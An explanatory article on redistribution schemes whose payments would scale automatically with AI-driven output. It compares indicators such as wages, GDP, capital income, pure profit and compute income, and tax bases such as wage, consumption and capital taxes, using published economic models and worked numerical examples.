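# Redistribution schemes that scale automatically with AI-driven economic output

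## What makes a payment scale automatically with output?

Most governments tax what people and companies earn and pay some of it out as transfers, such as pensions and family allowances, for which the recipient gives nothing in return. Legislators usually set the size of a transfer by vote or tie it to prices or wages. A smaller group of schemes ties the payment to output, so when the economy, an industry or a public investment fund earns more, everyone entitled to the payment receives more without a new law. The best-known example is Alaska, which for decades used a fixed formula to pay its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund.

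AI has drawn new attention to these schemes because it increasingly does work that companies used to pay people for. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *The future of tax policy* that the labor share, the part of national income that people receive as wages, salaries and benefits, has declined in recent decades, and that many economists expect AI to speed this up. The rest of national income is capital income, which consists of profits, interest, rents and the earnings of machines. If AI raises output mainly by raising capital income, a transfer tied to wages or funded by a tax on them will miss most of the gain.

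### Why a fixed payment fades

Suppose a country starts by paying everyone 10 percent of output per person, then keeps the dollar amount fixed. If output per person grows by 5 percent a year in dollars, the payment is worth 3.8 percent of output per person after twenty years. If it grows by 15 percent a year, the payment is worth 0.6 percent. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) likewise conclude in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that a fixed nominal basic income would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy, and sooner if growth is faster.

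Raising the payment with prices protects what it can buy, but its share of output still shrinks at the rate of real growth. That could be acceptable to a government that wants only to keep people out of poverty, and if AI made many goods cheaper, even a fixed sum might buy more each year. Land and housing are harder to keep affordable, because their supply is limited and richer buyers bid up the price. A government that wants citizens to share in the gains from AI needs a payment that grows with output.

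### Indicator, tax base and payout rule

Such a payment needs an indicator, a tax base and a payout rule. An indicator is the measured quantity, such as gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces in a year) or company profits, that the payment follows. A tax base is the income, sales or assets on which the government charges a levy. A payout rule is the formula that decides how much of the money collected goes out each year. Simple arithmetic connects them when a levy pays for the transfer:

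payment as a share of output = payout share × tax rate × (tax base ÷ output)

When the payout share and the tax rate are constant, the payment keeps pace with output only if the tax base does. Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and a labor share of 60 percent, and AI then doubles output to 200 while the labor share falls to 30 percent. The table shows what a 10 percent levy would collect on three bases, assuming the levy doesn't change how people work and invest.

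| 10 percent levy on | Output 100, labor share 60% | Output 200, labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and benefits | 6 | 6 |
| All income | 10 | 20 |
| Capital income | 4 | 14 |

Output has doubled, but the wage levy raises no more revenue than before, while the levy on capital income raises 3.5 times as much.

A scheme fails if any link is missing. In this example, a pension that follows wages would stay the same however much money the treasury had, because its indicator did not change. A payment that follows GDP would double, but a wage levy would cover only half of it. A levy on capital income could raise plenty of money, but a legislature could spend it on something else.

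The payout rule is the part of the scheme most exposed to politics. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of capital to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than capital revenue and output. A legislature can always change the formula, but if the formula is automatic, the payment grows unless a majority votes to stop it. Under US pension law, for example, the government already recalculates the thresholds in the benefit formula from wage statistics every year, without a vote in Congress.

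### How far present systems lean on wages

The US federal government took in $5.403 trillion in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Individual income taxes supplied 52.7 percent of that, social insurance taxes (mostly payroll taxes on wages) 33.5 percent, and corporate income tax 7.1 percent, according to the Republican staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee.

Labor's share of federal revenue depends on which taxes are counted as taxes on labor. Price and Suresh (2026), in the RAND study *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, count all individual and payroll taxes, which together made up 84 percent of 2024 revenue. This somewhat overstates labor's share, because people also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and business income. Korinek and Lockwood attribute about a fifth of the individual income tax to business and investment income and count the tax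 on retirement income as a tax on labor, which puts labor's share at roughly three quarters. Deducting the same fifth of individual income tax from the 2026 figures gives about 76 percent.

Labor income therefore supplies most of the tax revenue, and it is usually taxed at a higher rate than capital income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences for the European Union, where most countries tax labor more heavily. In its budget equation, when a share of national income moves from labor to capital, the treasury loses that share multiplied by the difference between the two tax rates. With illustrative rates of 35 percent on labor and 20 percent on capital, a five-point fall in the labor share would cost 0.75 percent of output.

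In their main scenario, machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services such as health and education. Output grows by 12 percent, but tax receipts grow by less, and the budget deficit widens by nearly one percent of output if public services keep up with demand. Almost all of the deterioration comes from the shift toward lightly taxed capital.

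In the same model, the outcome also depends heavily on which indicator benefits follow. In the main scenario, cash transfers grow in line with GDP. When Bastani and colleagues instead fix benefits in real terms or index them to wages, they shrink as a share of the economy by more than the deficit had widened. The budget can then improve because people who live on benefits fall behind everyone else.

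The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new jobs and advises against changing the tax base. It calculated that the labor share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent within a single year before US tax revenue dropped in dollar terms, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. The labor share has declined by an average of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. If that pace continues, a payment that relies on wage taxes would lag output only slightly. But ITIF's calculation concerns only whether revenue falls, and revenue can rise every year while growing more slowly than output, in which case a payment that depends on it would also lag.

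### Social Security, a pension indexed to wages

The funding and benefits of Social Security, the US public pension, both depend on wages. Employers and employees each pay 6.2 percent of earnings, up to a cap of $184,500 in 2026. The cap usually rises with the national average wage and will be $192,300 in 2027 (Bell, *Taxable Social Security wage base in 2027 will be $192,300*, 2026). Payroll taxes made up about 91 percent of the retirement fund's income in 2025, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). The payroll tax does not cover capital gains, dividends or business income, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, argues that this gap is harder to fix with a single formula than the program's shortfall is.

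Social Security benefits follow wages until a worker retires. Officials scale up each year's past earnings by the growth of the average wage up to the year the worker turns 60, then average the best 35 years into a monthly figure (Social Security Administration, 2026). The agency's *Automatic Determinations* gives the formula that converts this figure into a benefit. For people who become eligible in 2026, the monthly benefit at the normal retirement age is 90 percent of the first $1,286, plus 32 percent of the part between $1,286 and $7,749, plus 15 percent of anything above. A worker with average indexed earnings of $5,000 a month would get $2,345.80.

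The dollar thresholds also move with wages. The lower one was $180 in 1979. Officials multiply that by the ratio of the 2024 average wage ($69,846.57) to the 1977 average wage ($9,779.44), which gives $1,285.59, and round it to $1,286.

Once the pension starts, it rises only with prices. The Social Security Administration's *Estimates Under the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) projected price adjustments of 2.4 percent a year from 2027 and average wage growth of 4 percent or more. If that gap persisted for twenty years, a pension would lose about 30 percent of its value relative to wages. Nothing in the design refers to output, so if AI doubled GDP but left the average wage unchanged, new pensions would not grow.

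### A promise or a share of the revenue

A fixed formula sets the size of an indexed payment each year, based on an indicator. With an indexed promise, such as Social Security, the government owes that amount regardless of its revenue. With a revenue share, it pays out a fixed fraction of what a particular levy collects.

An indexed promise can outgrow its funding, as Social Security's already has for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects a cost of 15.37 percent of taxable payroll for 2026, against income before interest of 12.91 percent. Promised benefits follow the average wage, while revenue depends on the average wage multiplied by the number of workers, and low birth rates have made the number of pensioners grow faster than the number of contributors. The report projects that the retirement fund will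 run out of reserves in the last quarter of 2032. Unless Congress acts, the indexed promise would then become a revenue share, with benefits limited to incoming revenue, which would cover 78 percent of the scheduled amount.

AI could also widen the gap by eliminating many low-paid jobs and leaving the better-paid ones. The average wage would then rise, and the promised payments with it, while the total payroll that funds them fell.

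A government can keep an indexed promise by giving it an automatic claim on other money. The part of Medicare, the US health program for older people, that covers doctors' visits and prescription drugs works this way. The law resets premiums and the Treasury's contribution each year to match expected costs. The trustees consider it adequately financed indefinitely, but say it places steadily increasing demands on taxpayers. The arrangement moves the shortfall to the general budget, which itself depends mostly on wages.

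A revenue share cannot run out of money, because it never owes more than it has collected, but its recipients bear the risk that revenue will fall. US corporate income tax brought in $452.1 billion in fiscal 2025 and $381.4 billion in fiscal 2026, according to White House budget tables (2026). If a law had divided a tenth of it among some 340 million Americans, each would have received about $133 the first year and $112 the next. Total receipts rose 5 percent over the first eight months of the year, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026), so the drop did not reflect a general slump in revenue. A household cannot easily plan around an income that falls by a sixth, so the scheme would need reserves or payments based on a multi-year average to be of much use for paying rent.

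### Basic income and basic capital

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. No country has adopted one permanently. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have generally found only limited effects on how much people work. The definition doesn't specify where the money comes from or whether the payment grows, so a UBI may or may not scale with output. Indexing the payment does not by itself raise any funds. When Growiec and colleagues model a UBI as a fixed fraction of total disposable income with no new tax, the effect is the same as a cut in existing taxes on labor, capital and AI.

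Universal basic capital (UBC) gives everyone an equal share of capital, and people live partly on what their share earns. Garman's 2025 version would require large firms to transfer part of their stock market value to a public fund, which would issue the same number of "supershares" to each citizen. Payments then grow with the capital stock without any indexing formula. Growiec and colleagues insist that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because those short of cash would sell and ownership would become concentrated again.

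In Growiec and colleagues' model, a capital tax that funds a UBI produces the same after-tax income distribution as a UBC if the UBI is indexed to capital income. In practice, owners who keep their capital can hide it, move it abroad or campaign against the indexing rule, so Growiec and colleagues judge, speculatively, that inequality would end up higher under the tax. But UBC covers only the capital inside the scheme, so citizens gain nothing from AI firms that are foreign-owned or stay outside it.

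### Five candidate indicators

Proposals for AI-linked payments differ mainly in the quantity the payments are tied to. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of a wide range of levies, attributes the variety to AI being intangible, mobile and embedded in many different services. Five quantities recur in these proposals.

- GDP includes the value that AI adds to market output whoever receives the income, but it is a statistic, and a government that follows it still has to find a tax base.
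- Consumption, what households spend on goods and services, is already taxable through sales taxes, though it would miss whatever AI firms reinvest.
- Corporate profits capture gains that go to shareholders, either through a tax or through a windfall commitment, in which a company pledges in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profit.
- Compute, the processing power of the chips on which AI models are trained and run, and tokens, the units of text or data in which AI use is usually billed, measure AI activity directly and in physical quantities.
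- The returns of a public fund that owns shares in AI companies rise with the value of those companies, and Korinek and Lockwood see in them a form of insurance, since the returns stay modest if AI disappoints and grow automatically if it transforms the economy.

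## Where would income go if labor's share collapsed?

A payment tied to any of these five quantities grows with AI only if AI's gains raise that quantity. If labor's share fell a long way, the income could go to the owners of chips and data centers, to a few companies that can charge far more than their costs, or to customers through lower prices. Each outcome would make a different quantity the best one to tie payments to.

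### The labor share in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers in nonfarm businesses received 52.7 percent of the value those businesses produced, the lowest labor share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That quarter, the pay and benefits of all employees made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income that people and companies earn from production, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

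The two figures differ mainly in what they cover. The first leaves out farms and government and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for labor. The second covers the whole economy but includes only employees' pay. Other economists start from 57 or 60 percent. A law that tied a payment to the labor share would therefore have to specify which data series to use.

Profits have moved the other way. Over the year to the third quarter, profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent, while hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose 0.7 percent after inflation. AI probably explains little of this so far. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, credits a decade of ordinary automation, cost discipline and capital spending. Daco thinks labor's share could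 fall below 50 percent, because gains could stay concentrated among owners of capital and a limited number of firms. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), also found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity were small, in an analysis mostly finished in June. The record lows are therefore weak evidence about what AI will do, and economists who want to know where the income would go have turned to models.

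### Hardware, people and software

Growiec and colleagues built a model of production to trace how income shifts as AI improves. In it, the economy makes its output, Y, from two inputs. Physical capital, K, is the hardware: machines, buildings, robots and compute. The cognitive input, S, consists of the instructions that operate this hardware, and it comes from human cognitive work, H, and from AI software, AI. In symbols:

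Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

As an example of F and G, they use a standard form that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω), with ω < 0 or 0 < ω ≤ 1

The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. The exponents θ and ω set how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when the exponent is negative, so extra software achieves little without extra hardware to run it. They are perfect substitutes when the exponent is 1. Growiec and colleagues keep θ negative throughout because software always needs hardware. The model represents AI progress as a rise in ω, which is negative while people use AI as a tool and turns positive once AI can do every essential task by itself.

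In a competitive market each input earns what it adds to output. The shares of income that go to hardware, people and AI software are then:

π_K = α(K/Y)^θ

π_H = (1 − α)β(S/Y)^θ(H/S)^ω

π_AI = (1 − α)(1 − β)(S/Y)^θ(AI/S)^ω

The three shares add up to 1, and income shifts toward inputs that are scarce and hard to replace. Because θ is negative, hardware's share rises whenever output grows faster than the stock of hardware. Similarly, as long as ω is negative, people's share of the income going to the cognitive input rises whenever that input grows faster than human labor.

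The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. Hardware has a weight of 0.4 in output, people have a weight of 0.9 in the cognitive input, and θ is −1. Hardware and human work stay fixed while the AI input grows a thousandfold. Each cell gives the percentages of income going to hardware, people and software, in that order.

| AI input | AI as a tool (ω = −1) | Full automation (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
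| 1 | 40 / 54 / 6 | 40 / 54 / 6 |
| 10 | 42 / 57 / 1 | 56 / 21 / 23 |
| 100 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 88 / 1 / 11 |
| 1,000 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 99 / 0 / 1 |

When AI is only a tool, the supply of human labor limits output. Software becomes so plentiful that one more unit adds almost nothing, and labor keeps a stable share of a somewhat larger output. In this case, Growiec and colleagues expect the income share of AI software to rise at first and then shrink towards zero.

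Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks alone and people move to the tasks it cannot do. As the automated tasks become cheap, spending shifts towards those that still need people. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also explains why haircuts have become expensive relative to televisions. Labor again ends up with a stable share, although output grows more along the way and software's share may stay high for longer. Workers whose jobs consist of essential tasks that are hard to automate would probably see large raises, while those in fully automatable jobs would earn no more than it costs to have AI do the work.

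Under full automation, human labor no longer limits output and hardware becomes the scarce input. In the right-hand column of the table, people's share falls from 54 percent to almost nothing. Software's share rises from 6 to 23 percent and then drops to about 1 percent, because output cannot exceed 2.5 times its starting level with hardware fixed, however much AI there is. Growiec and colleagues also expect a temporary rise in software's share. The more existing machinery AI could operate, such as vehicles and factories built for people, the longer hardware would take to run short and the larger that rise would be. In reality, companies would also build more hardware, which would slow the whole process. A payment tied to the income of AI software, such as one funded by a tax on tokens, would rise and then fall.

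Hardware ends up with all income only if the cognitive input keeps outgrowing it. Yet Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, which under their formula would hold hardware's share constant below 100 percent. Labor's share would still vanish under full automation, but software would permanently keep some of the income. To capture both the hardware and software shares, an indicator would need to cover all capital income, not only income from hardware.

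The model also leaves out land and energy, which could become the scarce inputs if chips became plentiful. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today and may take a long time to earn much more. They aim to show broad directions and make no quantitative forecasts. They also leave markups and monopoly power open, assuming only that each input's pay roughly follows its contribution to output. The formulas therefore have no separate term for pure profit, the income left after paying for labor, machines and a normal return on investment. Pure profit could matter a great deal, because, as they observe, a handful of companies dominate the market for frontier models and AI firms seem to be charging low prices for now to grow quickly.

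### Two stages in the use of income

For a payment scheme, it matters who spends income as well as who first receives it. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the transition into two stages on this basis. In Stage 1, machines replace much human labor, but people remain the main consumers, and owners of capital still spend their income on houses, travel and services. In Stage 2, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of it for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more AI systems.

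They match each stage with the taxes that could still raise money. Today the tax on labor income is the main source of revenue, supplemented by taxes on consumption and capital income. In Stage 1 the labor tax becomes irrelevant, the consumption tax becomes the main source, and the tax on capital income remains a supplement. In Stage 2 the consumption tax becomes irrelevant too, which leaves only capital to tax.

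Korinek and Lockwood use a production function in which labor always receives a share 1 − α of output and capital receives α. A labor tax at rate τ then collects τ(1 − α) of output, which can never exceed labor's share. If labor's share fell to 5 percent, even a 50 percent tax would raise only 2.5 percent of output. As α approaches 1, the share of output that any labor tax could raise approaches zero.

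Korinek and Lockwood also separate pure profit from the normal return to capital. The normal return is what investors require, given the risk, to fund a project. Taxing it discourages investment, while taxing pure profit does not, because the owner would have invested anyway. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. An AI company's enormous profits may be far more than its investors required, or they may be compensation for taking a risk that did not pay off at most similar companies.

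For Stage 2, they treat the machine economy like a forest or a fishery, from which society can take some of the growth each year and leave the rest to multiply. In a simple version of the problem, the best annual tax rate on the capital of autonomous AI systems equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly estimate at around 4 percent. The tax matters most in this stage because without it the income would never reach people. Growiec and colleagues argue that for citizens of countries without leading AI firms, it makes no difference whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous machines.

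Korinek and Lockwood treat all of this as uncertain. Customers may keep paying for some goods and services because people provide them, which would preserve some labor income even if machines become extremely capable.

### Will the share really fall that far?

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* uses history to argue against a collapse. From the 1950s to 2023, the US labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent, even as computers and the internet changed a great deal of work. Displaced workers moved into other occupations, some of which the new technologies had created. ITIF also calculated how far the labor share would have to fall to keep tax revenue below its starting level for ten years. It would have to drop from 57 percent to about 47 percent in the second year and roughly 21 percent by the tenth, which ITIF considers close to implausible.

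ITIF assumed that GDP would grow at its average rate from 2004 to 2024, so its calculation does not describe an economy that AI has transformed. The historical evidence also covers only partial automation, since industrial machinery, computers and the internet each took over some tasks and left others to people. Growiec and colleagues also find that labor keeps a stable share in that case. They disagree with ITIF about whether AI will ever do every essential task. Precedent favors ITIF, but none of the earlier technologies could learn new work on its own.

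Another objection concerns speed. Ben Moll and Alex Imas are economists who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, and Imas leads work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, nevertheless argue that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Double-digit growth, they argue, would need five things to hold at once:

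- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- No AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

Their essay is about growth and does not forecast the labor share, but the first two conditions still affect it. If automation comes slowly, or if people spend their extra income on messy jobs and on services where human contact is part of the product, workers will keep a substantial share. Some early evidence suggests that automation is coming slowly. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites card and invoice data from the payments company Ramp, which showed that 56.1 percent of its US business customers were paying for AI in August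 2026, up only 0.4 percentage points in a month. But one month's figure cannot settle what will happen over a decade, and it counts firms that pay for AI without measuring how much work they hand over to it.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three scenarios up to 2030, without assigning them probabilities. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The last three rows of the table show percentages above a path without AI.

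| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| GDP | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Labor income | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Capital income | 0 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |

A short calculation reproduces the extreme scenario. In it, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, weighted by what employers used to pay for them, and does 90 percent of those without a person. No new tasks for people appear. Automation therefore takes 27 percent of labor's tasks, worth 0.27 × 60 = 16.2 percent of income. These tasks become 55 percent cheaper, but customers do not buy enough extra to make up for it, so spending on them falls by a third, to 10.9 percent. Adding the 40 percent that capital already had gives 50.9 percent. Higher demand for machines also raises what owners can charge for the use of capital by about 16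 percent, which lifts capital's share to nearly 55 percent and leaves labor with about 45.

Total labor income barely changes in that scenario because the economy is so much larger. Labor's 45 percent share of 132 is almost the same as 60 percent of 100. But the combined wages of people in management, professional, sales and office jobs fall 31 percent below the path without AI, and 17.9 percent of these workers are unemployed. Wages per worker in all other occupations rise 33.6 percent above that path.

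How the gains divide between capital and labor depends on how fast companies can add capital. In the standard long-run theory that Korinek and colleagues describe, investors keep building machines until the return falls back to normal, and the whole productivity gain goes to wages. There is not enough time for that by 2030, so the net return on capital rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. This long-run outcome looks far better for workers than the one Growiec and colleagues expect under full automation. The difference arises because Korinek and colleagues leave physical work outside AI's reach and stop at 2030, so people always have tasks that machines cannot do.

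Their results also assume that customers buy whatever the economy can produce. Nolan notes that a large loss of jobs would normally cut consumer spending and do further economic damage, which the model leaves out.

A fall in labor's share also need not make workers poorer. *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a post by Alex Tabarrok on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares labor income after ten years with and without AI. It assumes that without AI, output per person grows by 2 percent a year and labor receives 60 percent of it. If AI raised growth to 5 percent, labor's share could fall to about 45 percent without reducing total labor income, and at 10 percent growth it could fall to 28 percent. In Tabarrok's most dramatic case, growth is 10 percent and labor's share is 22.9 percent. A transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would then give workers as a group the same income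 they would have had without AI.

That is a modest sum for an economy growing so fast, which suggests that the labor share alone is a poor measure of hardship. But the benchmark is the income workers would have had without AI. With the transfer, workers would receive about 28 percent of income in a much larger economy, and nearly all of the extra output would go to the owners of capital. A payment that grows with AI-generated value is meant to share part of that gain rather than only replace a loss, so it matters which kind of capital income has grown.

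### An invented economy with three outcomes

Neither model can separate the kinds of capital income. Growiec and colleagues leave out pure profit, while Korinek and colleagues assume perfect competition and lump compute together with all other capital. An invented example shows what difference the separation makes. Output in the base year is 100, of which 60 goes to wages, 30 to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, 2 to the owners of compute and 8 to pure profit. AI then doubles real output, which takes about 15 years at 4.7 percent annual growth, and cuts labor's share to 20 percent.

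In outcome A, a few AI companies face little competition and keep their prices high, so pure profit rises sharply. In outcome B, rival companies compete away most of the profit, but chips and data centers are scarce, so their owners collect the gains. In outcome C, plentiful hardware and strong competition cut prices across the economy by 40 percent. Output in money terms is only 120, but it buys what 200 would have bought in the base year.

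| Income | Base year | A: profits concentrate | B: hardware is scarce | C: prices fall 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Ordinary capital | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Compute | 2 | 40 | 100 | 36 |
| Pure profit | 8 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Output in money | 100 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Output at base-year prices | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

The present economy offers hints of all three. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the business market, and Nolan reports Ramp data showing that 43.8 percent of US businesses paid for Anthropic's products in August 2026 and 39.8 percent paid for OpenAI's. A could result from concentration on that scale. Carollo and colleagues found rising prices for data center inputs such as memory chips, which fits B. Ramp's data also showed that the cost of a million tokens had fallen 41 percent since March, from about $1.15 to $0.68, and Ramp's chief economist described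 a price war. C would require prices to fall for most of what people buy, not just for AI.

Suppose a government sets a payment of 100 in the base year and ties it to one of five incomes. The next table shows how large the payment becomes in each case.

| Payment follows | A | B | C, in money | C, at base-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 67 | 67 | 40 | 67 |
| GDP | 200 | 200 | 120 | 200 |
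| All capital income | 400 | 400 | 240 | 400 |
| Pure profit | 875 | 125 | 125 | 208 |
| Compute income | 2,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 |

A payment that follows wages loses a third of its value in every outcome, even though output has doubled. A payment that follows GDP keeps its share of output. In outcome C, the GDP-linked payment grows by only 20 percent in money terms but buys twice as much, so a lawmaker who looked only at the money amount would underestimate the gain. In C, a payment fixed at 100 would also buy two-thirds more than in the base year, while in A and B it would buy the same amount as before.

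All capital income gives 400 each time, after adjustment for prices, because labor's share is 20 percent in all three outcomes. The multiple depends only on real output and on the share that does not go to labor:

multiple = (output after ÷ output before) × (1 − labor share after) ÷ (1 − labor share before)

If GDP doubles while labor's share falls from 60 to 20 percent, capital income grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 4. If labor's share stayed at 60 percent, capital income would double, as GDP does. If labor's share fell to zero, capital income would grow fivefold. A payment tied to all capital income therefore rises automatically when labor's share collapses, whichever owners benefit.

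Pure profit is a much less reliable guide. A payment linked to it becomes almost nine times as large when a few companies keep the gains, but only a quarter larger when the same gains go to owners of scarce hardware. In the second case the payment falls behind GDP, which has doubled, even though labor's share has collapsed just as far. A scheme linked to profits alone would depend on weak competition to keep up with GDP.

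Compute income grows fastest in every outcome, mostly because it starts at only 2, so tying a promised payment to it is dangerous. If the first payment equaled 5 percent of output and later payments grew in proportion to compute income, the payment would reach 250 in outcome B, more than the whole economy produces. If it grew with all capital income instead, it would reach 20, or 10 percent of output. A revenue share based on compute income would avoid that problem, but even a 50 percent levy would have raised just 1 percent of output in the base year.

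The steady result for all capital income also depends on how statisticians treat worn-out equipment. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, owners receive 11.5 percent of the value of their capital each year, but 5 points of that only replace wear. Chips lose their value faster than most buildings and machines. Suppose half of all compute income went to replacing old chips, and the payment followed capital income after this cost, with no deduction for ordinary capital. At base-year prices, the payment of 100 would become 359 in outcome A, 282 in B and 333 in C. It would still outgrow GDP in every case, but it would be smallest in B, where hardware is scarce, because more of the owners' income would go to replacing chips.

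## Can payments be indexed to GDP or to consumption?

A payment tied to GDP keeps pace with measured output whoever receives the income, which a payment tied to pure profit could not do in the invented economy above. The rule fits on one line:

payment per person = u × GDP ÷ population

Lawmakers choose u, the share of output to pay out. With u at 10 percent and output of $90,000 per person, roughly the US level, everyone would receive $9,000 a year. If output per person doubled, the payment would rise to $18,000 without a vote. The total cost always equals u times GDP, so it cannot rise as a share of GDP when the number of recipients grows, as Social Security's cost has. A consumption-linked payment works the same way, with household spending in place of GDP.

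### The funding gap

In the base year of the invented economy, a payment of 10 percent of GDP costs 10. Wages are 60, so a wage tax would need a rate of 16.7 percent to cover it. In outcome A, output doubles and wages fall to 40, so the payment costs 20 and the required rate rises to 50 percent. Outcomes B and C also need 50 percent, because the required rate is u divided by the labor share, which is 20 percent in all three outcomes.

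| Tax rate needed for a payment of 10% of GDP | Base year | Outcome A |
|---|---|---|
| On wages | 16.7% | 50% |
| On all income | 10% | 10% |
| On capital income | 25% | 12.5% |

These rates would come on top of existing taxes, and they are calculated as if people worked as much as before. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, working hours respond to take-home pay, and a wage tax can raise at most s ÷ (1 + εs) of output, where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly hours respond. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, the ceiling is 18 percent of output at a labor share of 20 percent and 9.5 percent at a labor share of 10 percent. At labor shares below 10 percent, no wage tax could pay for the transfer, even if the government spent nothing on anything else.

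A wage tax would also fail to share the gains from AI. In outcome A, workers would give up half their pay to fund a transfer that also goes to people who live off investments, while owners of capital would contribute nothing.

### Indexing without a new tax

A government could announce the payment and leave its taxes alone, which acts like a tax cut in the model of Growiec and colleagues. The reason lies in how the payment enters total disposable income, which they call Inc. It consists of after-tax earnings from work, capital and AI software, plus the payment. If the payment is a fraction u of Inc, then

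Inc = after-tax earnings ÷ (1 − u)

The payment scales up every kind of after-tax income by the same factor, so a tax rate of τ with the payment has the same effect on the total as a rate of 1 − (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − u) without it.

If the government in outcome A taxes wages at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent, it collects 46 and people keep 154. With u at 10 percent, the payment is 17.1, which raises disposable income to 171.1 and leaves the treasury 28.9 for everything else. The totals would be the same if the government had made no payment and instead cut the tax on wages to 27.8 percent and the tax on capital income to 11.1 percent.

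The equivalence holds only for the totals. Everyone receives the same amount of cash, so it helps a poor household far more than a tax cut would. But equal payments leave the dollar gap between any two people unchanged, and the government still has to borrow 17.1 or cut other spending by that much. Growiec and colleagues therefore treat the source of the money as the main question.

### The case for taxing consumption

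Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing what people spend in an economy where machines have displaced most workers. A constant consumption tax at rate τ has the same effect as a tax of τ ÷ (1 + τ) on wages and on the wealth that people already hold, so a 25 percent sales tax works like a 20 percent tax on both. A consumption tax reaches owners of capital who earn no wages, because they pay it whenever they spend.

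The tax also does not reduce the return on saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, someone with $125 can buy $100 worth of goods today. If investments earn 5 percent, that person can buy $105 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5 percent. A 20 percent tax on investment income would cut that return to 4 percent. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

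The main drawback of a consumption tax today is that it makes work less rewarding, as a wage tax does. That drawback shrinks as labor matters less for output. In an economy without labor, the government could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by raising the tax rate without limit and sharing out the proceeds. Korinek and Lockwood don't propose this. Long before the rate became that extreme, people would evade the tax or make things at home instead of buying them, and a tax on capital income would become a useful supplement.

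They calculate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, since those taxes raise about a quarter of GDP and consumption is about two-thirds of income. By the same arithmetic, paying out 10 percent of GDP would require another 15 percentage points. For comparison, the highest standard rate of value-added tax in the European Union is Hungary's 27 percent.

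Rich households save more of their income, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of income from poor households. Paying out the revenue in equal amounts reverses this. At a rate of 15 percent, a household that spends all of its $30,000 income pays $4,500 in tax, while one that earns $1 million and spends $300,000 pays $45,000. If each receives a payment of $9,000, the first gains $4,500 and the second loses $36,000. Growiec and colleagues also find that a consumption tax with equal payments reduces inequality, though by less than a tax on capital would. They assume that everyone spends the same fraction of income, so the actual reduction would probably be smaller.

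Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, expects consumption taxes to grow even if the labor share stays well above zero, and thinks a rich economy could tolerate the modest rates it would need. The disagreement is about how to spend the money. Weinzierl doubts that a large UBI would help displaced people live well and would rather subsidize work, including work that pays little today but gives people a sense of purpose.

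### When AI systems absorb the output

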